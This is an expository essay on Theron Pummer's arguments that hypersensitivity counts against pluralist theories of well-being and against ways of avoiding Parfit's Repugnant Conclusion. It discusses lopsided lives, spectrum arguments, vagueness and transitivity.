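# Theron Pummer on Lopsided Lives and the Repugnant Conclusion

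## Pummer's two chapters and the ideas they use

A theory of value ranks things as better or worse. Some theories rank lives by how well each goes for the person who lives it. Others rank populations, which can differ both in how many people exist and in how well those people live. Philosophers call the study of these population rankings population ethics. Theron Pummer, a professor of philosophy at the University of St Andrews, raises the same objection to theories of both kinds in two separate book chapters, which are easy to confuse.

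In *Lopsided Lives*, Pummer (2017) asks how good a life can be for someone when it scores very high on some goods and very low on others. Oxford University Press published the chapter on 9 November 2017 as chapter 13 of *Oxford Studies in Normative Ethics*, volume 7, edited by Mark Timmons. It deals only with theories of well-being and does not mention the Repugnant Conclusion, a much-discussed claim about very large populations.

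In a later chapter, *Sorites on What Matters*, Pummer considers a well-known argument for the Repugnant Conclusion and asks whether one can dismiss it as a trick that relies on small steps. The model for such a trick is the sorites puzzle, in which someone removes grains from a heap of sand one at a time and never finds the grain whose removal stops it being a heap. Pummer thinks the comparison is misleading. The chapter appeared on 20 January 2022 as chapter 18 of *Ethics and Existence*, a collection on the legacy of the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Jeff McMahan edited with three others. Parfit, who died in 2017, mentored Pummer early in Pummer's career. Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) raised most of the problems that population ethicists still work on.

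The two arguments have different subjects and conclusions, but both involve the charge that a theory makes value hypersensitive. Roughly, this means that, on the theory, a tiny difference in the facts makes an enormous difference in value by itself.

### What is good for a person

Philosophers use "well-being" to mean what is good *for* somebody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes this from other kinds of goodness with the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but is not good for the painting. Similarly, a gift to charity may be morally good, and good for the people it helps, but whether it is good for the giver is an open question.

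Pummer uses a life's overall well-being score to represent how good the whole life is for the person who lives it. Things that are good for the person raise the score, and things that are bad for them lower it. A life with a positive score is worth living. A life of unrelieved agony has a negative score and is worse for the person than no life at all. Pummer uses numbers largely for ease of presentation, and believes he could restate his puzzles without many of the numerical assumptions. This matters because several philosophers doubt that goodness can be measured on a single number line. Parfit (2016), for example, remarks in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* that five minutes of ecstasy could not be precisely 7.6 times better than ten hours of amusement.

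Many things are good for a person only because of what they lead to. Pummer's example is mint chocolate chip ice cream, which is good for him insofar as it gives him pleasure. Pleasure itself seems to make a life better whether or not it leads to anything else, which in his terms makes it non-derivatively good. The question for a theory of well-being is what else, if anything, is non-derivatively good.

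Hedonists hold that pleasure is the only non-derivative good for a person and pain the only non-derivative bad. Pluralists hold that there are at least two kinds of non-derivative good, and most think there are more. The usual candidates include knowledge, friendship, love, rationality and the satisfaction of desires. Most pluralists also count pleasure, so they disagree with hedonists only about whether it is the sole good. One can also hold that the sole good is something other than pleasure. A desire theorist, for instance, thinks that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants.

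Pummer divides what a life contains into hedonic goodness, which depends on its pleasure and pain, and nonhedonic goodness, which depends on everything else that pluralists have proposed as good in itself. He distinguishes how much of these a life *contains* from how much they *contribute* to its score. A hedonist can agree that a scholar's life contains an immense amount of knowledge and still hold that the knowledge in itself adds nothing to how well the life goes for the scholar. A pluralist might think that knowledge adds a lot at first, then less and less as it accumulates.

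### Two lives that feel the same

The most famous objection to hedonism is the experience machine, which Robert Nozick described in 1974. The machine would give you whatever experiences you valued most, such as writing a great novel, for the rest of your life, and you would not know you were on it. Nozick thought plugging in would be a serious mistake. Pummer uses a later version by the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which nobody has to choose whether to leave the life they have. This improves on Nozick's version, where refusing to plug in might show only that people are attached to what is familiar.

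Crisp's version compares two whole lives. In life A, a person has friends, loves people, understands a good deal about the world and gets much of what she wants. She also has a lot of pleasure and little if any pain. Life B feels exactly the same at every moment, but a supercomputer generates all the experiences in it. The person in life B has no real friends, and most of what she thinks she knows about her life is false. If pleasure is a matter of how an experience feels, which is the view Pummer favours, she has exactly as much pleasure and pain as the person in life A.

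A hedonist therefore has to give the two lives the same score. But life A seems to most people better for the person who lives it. Pluralists can easily explain this, since life A contains a great deal of friendship and knowledge that life B lacks, and they think these are good for her in themselves.

The pair counts against hedonism more directly than it counts for pluralism, because desire theorists can explain the difference too. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone who wants to write a great novel has not written one on the machine. Some hedonists reply that the experiences in the two lives are not the same, because what an experience is about depends partly on the world outside the head. But if the outside world can change a person's experience without her being able to notice, it is hard to see why it could not change the value of her life directly.

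A better reply accepts that the intuition is strong but questions its source. People who aim at pleasure all the time tend to get less of it, because they cannot become absorbed in a book or a game. Those who believe that such activities matter for their own sake probably end up with more pleasure. If so, hedonism itself gives people a reason to hold this belief, and their holding it is weaker evidence that it is true. Pummer does not press this defence. He concedes that hedonism is counterintuitive about the two lives, and looks for cases in which pluralism is at least as counterintuitive.

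A lopsided life, in Pummer's sense, scores very low on some types of good and very high on others. Life B is lopsided because it is full of pleasure and has almost no other goods. Pummer reverses this imbalance to get the lives that *Lopsided Lives* is about, which have very little pleasure, a lot of pain, and a great deal of knowledge, friendship, rationality and satisfied desire. An example would be a scientist who is in severe pain for most of her life but makes one discovery after another, keeps devoted friends and achieves nearly everything she set out to do.

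Hedonists can easily conclude that the scientist's life goes badly for her because it is painful. Pluralists believe that her discoveries and friendships are good for her in themselves, so they have to decide whether enough of them could outweigh the pain, and by how much. Many people, including pluralists, feel that there must be some limit to how good a life like hers could be for the person living it, and Pummer's argument starts from that feeling.

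### The Repugnant Conclusion

Parfit gave the Repugnant Conclusion its name in 1984. Take any population of ten billion or more people who all live extremely well. According to the conclusion, we can imagine a far larger population that would be better, if nothing else relevant differs, even though its members "have lives that are barely worth living" (quoted in Arrhenius 2013, *Repugnant Conclusion*). Each of these lives has a slightly positive score, meaning that the person living it is slightly better off than if their life had contained nothing good or bad. Most philosophers, Parfit included, find it hard to accept that enough such lives could be better than ten billion excellent ones.

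Simple addition leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose an excellent life scores 100 and a life barely worth living scores 1. Ten billion excellent lives then have a total of one trillion. A trillion lives at 1 have the same total, so anyone who ranks populations by total well-being must prefer a trillion and one of them to the ten billion excellent lives. The same reasoning applies if the poorer lives score only 0.01 each, though it then takes more than a hundred trillion of them. In general, if *N* people live at level *Q*, a population at any lower positive level *q* has a greater total if it contains more than *NQ*/*q* people, and a large enough population is always possible in principle. Parfit compares the total to the milk in a vast heap of bottles that each hold a single drop.

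Parfit argues that rejecting the total view is not enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, because it also seems to follow from the much weaker belief that anyone's existence makes the world in one way better if that person's life is worth living. Ranking worlds by average well-being instead of the total does avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. But as Arrhenius notes, it also implies that a world with one person in constant torment is worse than a world with millions of people in very slightly milder torment, since the average in the second world is a little higher.

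Another response is to accept the conclusion and explain away its repugnance. Perhaps people recoil only because they cannot imagine very large numbers, and so fail to see how much value many billions of modest lives could hold. Parfit was not persuaded, since someone who cannot picture a trillion people can still understand the belief that *no* number of such lives would be better.

Pummer focuses on a spectrum argument, which reaches the Repugnant Conclusion without relying on total well-being. It proceeds through many small steps, each trading a slight loss in quality of life for a large gain in the number of people. Someone who resists the argument by refusing one of the trades has to explain what happens at that step, which is where hypersensitivity becomes relevant.

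### Hypersensitivity

Pummer defines one sort of property as hypersensitive to another when a slight difference in the second makes a radical difference in the first. He gives two examples. In one, two people behave identically all their lives, except that one utters one more mild obscenity, and for this reason alone she deserves hell while the other deserves heaven. In the other, two lives match in every detail except for one stubbed toe, and the life without it is radically better. Both suppositions seem absurd. In *Lopsided Lives* the corresponding slight difference is an extra "tiny drop of pain".

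Hypersensitivity requires the slight difference to make the large difference by itself, not through its further effects. A feather that lands on one side of a perfectly balanced scale may tip it, and the scale may knock over the first in a long row of dominoes. The result could matter a great deal, but this is not hypersensitivity, because once the dominoes have fallen the two situations differ by much more than a feather. Pummer makes the same point about a runner who is slightly faster and so wins a big race, and about a one-second delay that changes which child a couple conceives. The obscenity is puzzling only because nothing else follows from it, and if it had started a riot, it would be like these other cases.

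Sharp boundaries are not a problem in themselves. In countries where people can vote from the age of 18, a single day makes a large difference to someone's legal rights only together with the law that sets that age, and Pummer counts the law as part of the difference. The boundary between ninety-nine grains and at least a hundred is harmless for a simpler reason. Having the property of being at least a hundred grains differs from lacking it by just one grain, so there is no large further difference for that grain to explain.

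Most philosophers accept that two situations cannot differ in value unless they differ in some other way. Hypersensitivity is compatible with this, since there is always some other difference, even if it is only a stubbed toe. But it conflicts with the stronger principle that a large difference in value requires a large difference in the underlying facts. "Large" and "slight" are vague, and a stubbed toe that is trivial over a lifetime may be all one can think about for a minute. Pummer suggests reading the terms relatively. Two situations differ slightly if they are, say, N per cent similar, where N is very close to 100, and they differ enormously in value if one is M times better than the other, where M is as large as one likes.

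It is less clear how strong the objection is. In *Lopsided Lives*, Pummer admits that he cannot offer much of an argument against hypersensitivity there; he finds it implausible and reports that many others do too. He still uses the objection in other debates. In *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity*, Pummer (2017) uses it to defend the view that a slightly milder pain is worse than a more intense one if it lasts long enough. In *The Worseness of Nonexistence*, he uses it to argue that never existing can be worse for someone, though he grants that not everyone shares his intuition. The objection is useful because it applies so widely, but for the same reason, a reader who is willing to accept hypersensitivity has the start of a reply to all four works.

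### Two tests

To test a theory of the good life, one takes a lopsided life like the scientist's and asks whether, on that theory, enough knowledge and friendship could make it as good as one likes despite the pain. If they could, the theory conflicts with the feeling that there is a limit to how good such a life can be. If they could do so only in a life with less pain, there is a boundary somewhere between the two lives. One then compares two lives on either side of that boundary that differ by no more than a drop of pain. If one is radically better than the other, the theory makes well-being hypersensitive. A pluralist can avoid the boundary by capping what such goods contribute to any life, though Pummer thinks this creates other problems.

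For a theory of which populations are better, one starts with ten billion excellent lives and lowers their quality a little at a time, adding any number of people at each step. Anyone who denies the Repugnant Conclusion, and who accepts that a series of changes for the better must end in something better, must hold that at some step no number of extra people makes up for the slight drop in quality. One then takes two populations of equal size, one at the quality level just before that step and one at the level just after it, and compares each with a much smaller population at the higher level. If one of the two is radically better than the small population and the other is not better than it at all, Pummer also counts that as hypersensitivity.

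## Testing a theory of well-being on lives of great pain and great achievement

The simplest pluralist theory adds up everything good and bad in a life. Suppose the scientist has no pleasure, her pain takes 1,000 points off her score, and each unit of knowledge or friendship adds one point. Then 1,001 units of these goods make her life worth living, and a million units give her a score of 999,000. On this theory, her score can rise without limit however much she suffers. In *Lopsided Lives*, Pummer looks for a version of pluralism that avoids this result without leading to one just as hard to believe.

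### Choosing a constraint

Pummer starts with constraints that a plausible theory might have to satisfy. Under the most demanding one, No Pleasure, No Well-Being, a life without pleasure cannot have a positive score, however much nonhedonic goodness it contains. Hedonists accept this, and so do some of their opponents, including Robert Adams and Shelly Kagan. Others, including Alexander Sarch, reject it. Sarch's *Multi‐Component Theories of Well‐being and Their Structure* also argues that the mathematically simplest ways of combining several goods fail. The problem with the constraint is that it also applies to painless lives. A woman who feels neither pleasure nor pain, but loves her children and understands a good deal of physics, may well have a life worth living.

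Enough Pain, Limited Well-Being covers only lives that contain no pleasure and at least a certain finite amount of pain. The well-being scores of these lives cannot exceed some finite limit, L, no matter how much nonhedonic goodness one adds. The stronger constraint entails this one, but this one still allows that a painful, pleasureless life can be worth living, or even quite good. It leaves both the amount of pain and L open, so someone could set the amount at fifty years of agony and L at a million. To deny it, one must hold that *no* finite amount of pain, in a life without pleasure, limits how well the life can go. Further goods can still add well-being under the constraint, since the score could approach L without reaching it, with each discovery adding less than the one before.

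A pluralist might still object that a fixed total of pain could fill just two years of a ten-thousand-year life, and that enough friendship in the other 9,998 years could perhaps make that life as good as one likes. Pummer therefore has a third constraint, Enough Pain at Each Time, Limited Well-Being, which covers only pleasureless lives with at least a certain amount of pain at every moment. He thinks this is even harder to deny. Anyone who denies it must believe that a person in constant agony, however intense, could be better off than anyone who has ever lived, given enough friends and discoveries.

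Hedonists satisfy all three constraints without effort, since on their view a life with no pleasure scores zero at best.

Pummer accepts that a pluralist could simply deny the second constraint. One reason to be wary of the feeling behind it is that people who picture the scientist's life probably imagine a dozen discoveries and a few close friends, not a million of each. But Parfit's answer to the same point about the Repugnant Conclusion, that one can understand a claim about any number without picturing it, applies here too.

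The other reason seems to me stronger, because it concerns what the intuition is about. Suppose the scientist's agony stays the same, but the rest of her life contains ecstasy instead of knowledge. A hedonist who adds up pleasure and pain has to say that enough ecstasy makes up for any finite agony, and that still more can raise the scientist's score without limit. *Minimalist views of wellbeing* (2023) treats this kind of offsetting as a problem for hedonistic, preference-based and objective list theories alike. Readers who find it as hard to accept with ecstasy as with knowledge have an intuition about agony, and it counts against ordinary hedonism as well. Pummer's constraints do not show this, because they cover only lives without pleasure.

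### Trying a threshold

A pluralist who accepts the second constraint might say that the ceiling L applies only to lives that contain at least the critical amount of pain. In a life with less pain, enough nonhedonic goodness can raise the score to any level. This fits a common view that decades of agony limit how well a life can go, but a lifetime of occasional headaches does not.

Pummer tests this proposal with two lives, C and D. Both contain a lot of pain and no pleasure, and they are identical except that D contains exactly the critical amount of pain and C contains a tiny drop less. Both lives then gain the same knowledge and friendships. In this example, the pain subtracts about 1,000 points from each life, L is 500, and each unit of these goods adds one point wherever no ceiling applies. With 10,000 units, C scores about 9,000 and D at most 500. With a million units, C scores about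 999,000 and D still at most 500. The gap can be as large as one likes, although the lives differ by only a drop of pain. That drop doesn't reduce the knowledge or friendships in D, so this is hypersensitivity in the strict sense.

Letting the ceiling rise gradually as pain decreases does not help if the ceiling disappears at some point. A life on one side of that point then has a ceiling, perhaps a very high one, and a nearly identical life on the other side has none. Pummer also briefly mentions the reply that the boundary is vague, which comes up again for the Repugnant Conclusion.

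A pluralist could let the other goods count without limit only in lives that have enough pleasure and not too much pain. But a life that just meets both requirements differs only slightly in pleasure and pain from one that just misses both, and the other goods would count without limit only in the first. A slight difference can also have a large effect if pleasure multiplies the value of the other goods, with no explicit threshold. If knowledge contributes its own amount times the amount of pleasure in the life, a million units of knowledge add nothing to a life with no pleasure but add 10,000 points to a life with a hundredth of a unit of pleasure.

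A more attractive proposal is that each good must come with some pleasure of its own. A friendship would count in full only if the person enjoyed it, which could mean that the pleasure must occur at the same time as the friendship, result from it, or be about it. Pummer replies with another pair of lives, G and H, each containing a million nonhedonic goods. Each good in G comes with exactly the required amount of pleasure, while each good in H comes with a billionth of a unit less, for a total shortfall of a thousandth of a unit. If H also contains slightly more pain, enough to reach the critical amount, its score cannot exceed L, while G's score has no such limit.

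This example is less troubling than lives C and D, where the gap between the scores of a single pair of lives grows without limit as we add goods. Here, each bigger gap requires a new pair of lives with a smaller shortfall. If we kept the shortfall fixed and went on adding goods, the two lives would end up with very different amounts of pleasure, and it would be no surprise that their scores were very different. Pummer says explicitly that we must fix the number of goods first and the size of the shortfall second. He also assumes that pleasure can vary continuously. If there is a smallest possible difference in pleasure, a million such differences might not add up to a slight one, and a pluralist who requires each good to come with its own pleasure would have a better case.

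The same method applies to pain at each moment. For a life of any given length, some difference in intensity is small enough that it adds up to little over the whole life, just as a long rectangle has almost no area if it is narrow enough.

### Trying a limit

All of these proposals put a ceiling on some lives but not on others, so two similar lives can fall on opposite sides of the boundary. If every life had a ceiling, there would be no such boundary.

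One way to get this result is to say that no life could contain more than a certain amount of knowledge, friendship and so on. This is obviously true of human lives, but Pummer is asking about all possible lives in the widest sense, including those that the laws of nature rule out. There is no limit to how long such a life could be, so a being who acquired knowledge and friends at a normal human rate could eventually have any amount of them. The being could also acquire them faster, and Pummer asks whether an omnipotent being couldn't fit as much knowledge and friendship as it wanted into a life of one second.

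To answer the objection that the maximum may depend on how much pleasure and pain a life contains, Pummer divides a very long life in two. One half contains all the pain and pleasure, and the other contains any amount of knowledge, freedom and satisfied desire. He concedes that this is less convincing for love or the appreciation of beauty, which may be impossible without pleasure. But he thinks we can separate the pleasure in such goods from the rest. If we imagine a person taking gradually less pleasure in a beautiful thing, we eventually reach someone who is conscious of its beauty but feels no pleasure. A pluralist who thinks that beauty benefits only those who enjoy it will deny that anything good is left then. Pummer's division does not refute this pluralist, but it shows that the question remains open for any good that is supposed to count by itself.

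The third constraint leaves no painless half for the other goods. A pluralist can then say that nobody in constant agony could acquire much knowledge or many friends. Pain gets in the way of almost everything. *Why Pain Matters More than Pleasure for Well-Being* describes it as partially self-defeating, because it motivates us to pursue certain ends but also distracts us from pursuing them.

Pummer's reply relies on a familiar thought experiment about colour, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* describes. In it, ripe tomatoes produce the kind of visual experience that grass actually produces, and vice versa. Pummer thinks pleasure and pain could be inverted in a similar way. If a life has a great deal of pleasure at every moment, no pain, and any amount of nonhedonic goodness, swapping the feelings produces a life of constant, intense pain with all its knowledge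 and friendships intact. He admits that this will not persuade people who doubt that such inversions are possible.

They have good reasons for their doubt. Scientific American's *Why the Mystery of Consciousness Is Deeper Than We Thought* describes "pain-pleasure inverts", who feel great pleasure when someone stabs them, and scream and run away because of that pleasure. These creatures seem nonsensical, but anyone who thinks that feelings can be separated from the behaviour they usually cause has to treat them as conceivable. Mørch argues in *Phenomenal Powers* that the two cannot be separated like this. On her view, pain makes anyone who feels it try to avoid it, simply because of how it feels, unless some other motive interferes. If so, we cannot swap the scientist's feelings and leave everything else the same, since a woman who loved going to her laboratory would now be trying to get out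 of it. But Mørch allows that people put up with pain for other reasons, such as to clean a wound. A being devoted enough to her work might stay in the laboratory for her whole life, fighting the urge to leave. So even if Mørch is right, the life Pummer needs may be possible, though imagining a swap does not show that it is.

The inversion also presupposes that pleasure and pain are kinds of feeling. On the main rival view, an experience is pleasant because the person likes it or wants it. Turning her pleasure into pain would then change what she likes and wants, but the swap was supposed to leave goods such as satisfied desires intact. Pallies and Dietz, in *The Dilemma for Attitude Theories of Pleasure*, criticise versions of this view on which liking something need not feel like anything in particular. On those versions, two people could have days that felt exactly the same, even though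 one day was extremely pleasant and the other miserable. This criticism supports Pummer's assumption about what pleasure is, but it does not show that the inversion is possible, since Mørch also treats pain as a feeling.

If the doubters are right, a pluralist has a fairly comfortable position. She can deny the second constraint, arguing that a ten-thousand-year life could be wonderful despite two years of agony. She can also accept the third, arguing that a person in constant agony could never acquire enough of the other goods. If a life with slightly less pain goes much better, it is because it contains many more friendships and discoveries, which can explain the large difference in well-being.

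### Capping what the goods contribute

Pluralists who do not want to rely on claims about what is possible can instead use a contributory limit, which lets a life contain any amount of nonhedonic goodness but caps how much that goodness can add to the life's score. The cap might be the same for every life or depend on how much pleasure and pain a life contains. In an example that works for both kinds of cap, Pummer supposes that the cap is 1,000 points for each of four painless lives, and that their scores approach it without reaching it.

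| Life | Units of pleasure | Units of nonhedonic goodness | Points these add to the score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| P | 100 | 200 | 999 |
| Q | 100 | 5 | 300 |
| V | 100 | 20,000,000 | 999.999 |
| W | 100 | 500 | 999.99 |

Lives P and Q differ by 195 units of nonhedonic goodness, which makes a difference of 699 points. Lives V and W differ by 19,999,500 units, which makes a difference of only 0.009 points, though the gap in goods is about a hundred thousand times as large. Pummer finds it implausible that such goods could matter a great deal in one comparison while a vastly greater difference in them counts for almost nothing in another.

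I doubt that this is as bad as hypersensitivity. Most people already believe that a tenth close friend adds less to a life than a first, and the table extends that belief to enormous quantities. The pluralist can also raise the cap from 1,000 points to a billion. The odd comparisons then involve amounts of friendship and knowledge so far beyond human experience that few of us have firm views about them. But a cap that high satisfies the constraint only technically. The scientist in constant pain could still, in principle, have a life hundreds of millions of points better than any ordinary happy one, which is what seemed wrong to begin with.

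A low cap creates another problem if there is no similar cap on the badness of pain. Suppose a very long life has no pleasure, one point's worth of pain each year, and flourishing friendships throughout. With a cap of 1,000, this life stops being worth living after a thousand years at the latest, even if every year is just like the one before. Pummer adds that caps on whole lives lead to a further kind of hypersensitivity, which depends on how one counts lives, but he does not give the argument in the chapter.

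### The big crunch

Pummer compares the development of theories of well-being to the history of the universe. It began with a big bang, when intuitions in favour of knowledge, friendship, freedom and other goods led to ever broader and more complicated kinds of pluralism. It may now be heading for a "big crunch", in which intuitions about lopsided lives and hypersensitivity leave only very simple theories, with hedonism the obvious candidate.

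Pummer's commitment to hedonism is cautious. He calls it a "defensible claim" that hedonism is less implausible than hypersensitivity, and less implausible than denying the second constraint, or at least the third. He does not say that this makes hedonism the best theory, partly because similar arguments could be made for other goods. A desire theorist might propose that a life with no satisfied desires and enough frustrated ones can only be so good, whatever else it contains. Someone who thinks rationality is the sole good might say the same about a life with no rationality and a great deal of irrationality. If pluralists could not accommodate these constraints either, the big crunch would support choosing one of several one-good theories, but would not show which one.

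Pummer suspects that it will be hard to make these parallel arguments as strong as his own, and he seems to be right about frustrated desires. Suppose a woman never gets anything she wants, but has loving friends and enjoys nearly every day. It is much less clear that there must be a limit to how good her life could be than it is for someone in constant agony. Even if some of the parallel arguments succeed, he thinks hedonism might still have an advantage, because almost everyone agrees that pleasure and pain matter in themselves, and there is far less agreement about the other goods. This agreement supports hedonism less than it seems to, since most pluralists share it. Hedonists also have their own difficulty with very long lives of mild pleasure.

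The verdict therefore depends on how serious the objections to hedonism are. Eden Lin, a philosopher at Ohio State University, thinks they are serious enough to reject it. In *Philosopher Spotlight* (2021), Lin argues that the experience machine gives us reason to reject the idea that well-being depends only on how a person's experiences feel, and finds the existing arguments for that idea unsuccessful. Lin is inclined towards an objective list theory, a kind of pluralism on which at least one basic good does not depend essentially on a person's attitudes. In *Pluralism about Well‐Being* (2014), Lin also argues for pluralism in a way that does not require us to identify a single basic good.

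Lin (2024) has since addressed the problem of lopsided lives directly in *Pleasure, Pain, and Pluralism about Well-Being*, published in the *Philosophical Quarterly*. Lin grants that there is intuitively a finite limit to how well your life can go if, for example, you never feel any pleasure and spend two years in unrelenting agony. The article defends pluralism against the simplest version of the objection and then against Pummer's more sophisticated one. Pummer had seen an earlier manuscript of Lin's, "Well-Being and Hedonic Indispensability", when *Lopsided Lives* went to press. He calls it a good reply and says he can answer it, but leaves his answer out because Lin's paper was still unpublished and because part of the answer depends on the problem about counting lives.

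## Testing a way out of the Repugnant Conclusion

Suppose ten billion people have excellent lives, each at level 100. Many of us would agree that a large enough population at level 99 would be even better, and a hundred billion people might be enough. A trillion people at level 98 could be better still, and so on. If the population grows tenfold with each one-point drop, ninety-nine steps lead to 10^109 people at level 1, with lives barely worth living.

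In *Sorites on What Matters*, Pummer derives the Repugnant Conclusion from three premises. Finite Spectrum is the premise that a finite series of levels leads from a very high quality of life to a very low but positive one, with only a slight difference between neighbouring levels. Tradeoffs is the premise that, for any number of people at one level, some number of people at the next level down would be better. Transitivity then links the steps, so that the last population is better than the first. "Slight" has to mean the same amount throughout, because if each drop were half the previous one, as in 100, 75, 62.5, 56.25, the series would never get below 50.

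One can avoid the conclusion by refusing one of the trades, dismissing the argument as a version of the heap puzzle, giving up Transitivity, or denying that small steps connect the top and bottom levels.

### Refusing one of the trades

Tradeoffs applies at every level, so denying it requires only one exception. Suppose the exception lies between levels 50 and 49, and no number of people at 49 would be better than ten billion people at 50. Ten trillion people at 50 would still be radically better than ten billion at 50, since there are a thousand times as many. But ten trillion people at 49 would not be better than ten billion at 50. A drop of one point per person would therefore turn a radically better outcome into one that is not better at all, which is hypersensitivity. With ten quadrillion people, the same one-point drop would produce an even larger gap.

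This derivation assumes that a radically larger number of people with equally good lives is radically better. Some philosophers deny that extra happy people make the world better in any way, so they would reject the spectrum argument at its first step. Others think a life adds value only if it is above some critical level, which is higher than the level at which a life becomes worth living. Parfit objects that, on one version of this view, it would not matter whether people below the critical level had fairly good lives or lives barely worth living.

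One can also apply a contributory limit to populations, so that extra good lives add less and less value, up to a ceiling. Parfit thinks that no such ceiling could apply to lives full of suffering. In *Reasons and Persons*, he argued that combining a ceiling on happiness with unlimited suffering leads to what he called the Absurd Conclusion. His argument involves an enormous population in which one person in every ten billion has a wretched life and everyone else flourishes. When the ceiling applies separately to each period, this outcome would be wonderful if the people lived in different centuries, but terrible if they all lived at once, because the suffering would keep adding up after the happiness had reached its ceiling. Nebel (2022), in *Totalism without Repugnance*, adds that the value of creating someone would depend on how many people already live on distant planets, which seems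 irrelevant to what we should do here.

### Changing one person at a time

A critic can accept the assumption about numbers and still deny that the drop from 50 to 49 is slight. Ten trillion people each lose a point, and many tiny losses can add up to a large one, as the drops in Parfit's milk bottles do. Pummer finds this objection plausible and answers it by lowering people from 50 to 49 one at a time.

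We start again with ten billion people at 50. One of them drops to 49, and we add as many extra people at 49 as we like. If some number of extra people makes up for this loss, we lower a second person and add more people, and so on. After ten billion steps, everyone is at 49. If each step was an improvement, Transitivity implies that enough people at 49 are better than ten billion at 50, which the critic denied. So the critic has to say that, at one of these steps, no number of extra people can make up for one person losing a single point.

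Suppose this happens when six billion people are still at 50 and there are already a trillion at 49.

| Population | People at 50 | People at 49 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before the step | 6 billion | 1 trillion |
| With many more people | 6 billion | 1 quadrillion |
| With many more people, and one person slightly worse off | 6 billion minus 1 | 1 quadrillion plus 1 |

The second population is radically better than the first, but the third is not better than the first at all. The second and third differ by only one point in one person's life, which seems a slight difference.

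The assumption about numbers now has to cover mixed populations, which makes it easier to reject. Someone who cares about both average and total well-being could welcome a quadrillion people at 49 on their own, but not as an addition to six billion people who are better off. Nebel's point about distant planets counts against this response too, because the response makes the value of the extra people depend on who else exists.

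"Slight" and "radical" are vague, so Pummer also defines hypersensitivity by comparing two kinds of difference. There is some hypersensitivity when a difference of the first kind is no greater than a difference of the second kind, yet affects value at least as much as any number of differences of the second kind together. In this example, the first kind is one person's being at 50 rather than 49, and the second is the existence of an extra person at 49. Losing one point is a smaller change than adding a whole life at 49, but the loss cancels out everything that any number of these lives could add.

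Hypersensitivity defined this way comes in degrees. It is greater when the loss is smaller compared with the value of an added life, and when the added lives could have more value together. We can make the steps in the spectrum as small as we like, so that each drop is, say, only a thousandth of the value of a life at the lowest level. Pummer also thinks it plausible that extra people add more value at higher levels. If so, refusing a trade near the bottom of the spectrum involves less hypersensitivity than refusing one near the top. But a critic who waits until level 2 to refuse a trade has already accepted that enough people at level 2 would be better than ten billion people at level 100, which is hardly less repugnant than the original conclusion.

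### The comparison with a heap

Many philosophers suspect that the spectrum argument is just another sorites argument. If we are right to reject the premise that removing one grain never turns a heap into a non-heap, perhaps we can reject Tradeoffs just as comfortably.

Parfit's short answer was that the steps in a sorites make no difference, while each step in the spectrum argument makes things better. Pummer thinks this is too quick, because we can rewrite the spectrum argument to look much more like a sorites. We compare each population with the original ten billion people at 100, and assume that if enough people at one level would be better than that original population, enough people at the next level down would be too. This assumption has the same form as the premise about grains, and it follows from Tradeoffs and Transitivity.

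Some sorites arguments also change two things at once. We could flatten a cone of sand slightly at each step while adding a vast number of grains, and suppose that each pile is "heapier" than the last. It would follow, absurdly, that a thin, flat layer of sand is heapier than a perfect cone. Pummer doubts that these steps are very convincing, but he grants the likeness for the sake of argument.

Pummer denies that arguments with the same structure must have the same solution. Whether some sand is a heap can be just a matter of whether there are enough grains, suitably arranged. For some numbers of grains there may be no yes-or-no answer, but this is not deeply puzzling, since "heap" and "not a heap" are then two descriptions of the same situation. But when a doctor very gradually anaesthetises a patient, it seems that at each moment there either is or is not something it is like to be the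 patient, even if nobody can tell when this changes. Pummer thinks "better" is more like "conscious" than like "heap", because one population's being better than another and its not being better are two different ways for things to be.

*How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion* (Chang 2021) supports this with a test. If it is indeterminate whether a man with thinning hair is bald, we can settle the matter by tossing a coin. But if we toss a coin to decide which of two very different poems deserves a school prize, the question of which is better remains open. Importance doesn't explain the difference, since little depends on a school poetry prize.

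Nebel is more relaxed about vagueness in ethics. Whether someone's consent was free and informed can be vague, for example, yet it can determine whether an act is permissible. Nebel also points out that those who simply add up well-being must draw a line between lives worth living and lives worse than nothing, and a nanosecond of pleasure could determine which side a life falls on. This example seems harmless, because the nanosecond changes the life's value by only a nanosecond's worth of pleasure. The consent example is harder for Pummer to set aside, since the difference between a permissible act and a serious wrong is not small.

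Pummer argues that, even if vague words have sharp boundaries, a boundary in the sand series is much easier to accept than one in the population series. Suppose that, at some degree of flatness, no number of extra grains makes up for the pile being slightly flatter. This does not involve hypersensitivity, because adding grains to a nearly flat layer does not make it radically heapier, and may not make it heapier at all. Adding people with good lives, by contrast, does seem to make a population much better.

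Theories of vagueness do not remove this problem. Epistemicists believe that a vague word has a precise boundary that we cannot know, so an epistemicist who denies Tradeoffs must accept hypersensitivity at some unknown level. Supervaluationists believe that a vague word can be made precise in many acceptable ways, and that a sentence is true if it is true on all of them. One way of making "better" precise might put the boundary between 50 and 49, and another between 32 and 31. If every way puts it somewhere, then "there is a boundary" is true, even though no sentence giving its exact location is true. Supervaluationists avoid an arbitrary location but still have to accept that hypersensitivity occurs.

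Pummer compares this to a hundred possible worlds with identical natural facts, of which ninety-nine are very good and one is not good at all. Saying that it is indeterminate which world is the exception would not make this easier to believe. A philosopher who gives up classical logic might avoid saying that there is a boundary anywhere, but Pummer rules this out by claiming that every question about betterness has a yes-or-no answer.

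### Giving up Transitivity

If betterness is not transitive, we can accept every trade and still deny that the final population is better than the first. The philosopher Larry Temkin argues that spectrum arguments give us strong reason to reject Transitivity, though he does not conclude that it is false. In *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity*, Pummer replies with a version of Temkin's example about pain.

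The series starts with two years of torture and ends with the pain of a mildly annoying hangnail. Each pain is just noticeably milder than the one before but lasts much longer, and seems worse overall. Transitivity then implies that enough years of hangnail pain would be worse than two years of torture, which is hard to believe.

One could block this by saying that extra years of pain eventually stop mattering much. Pummer answers with an example from Caspar Hare. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether you die immediately or suffer for a very long time before dying. Someone offers you a candy bar if the toss spares you the suffering, but you must suffer for vastly longer if it doesn't. If the extra years made the pain barely any worse overall, this could be a good deal, but it seems clearly a bad one.

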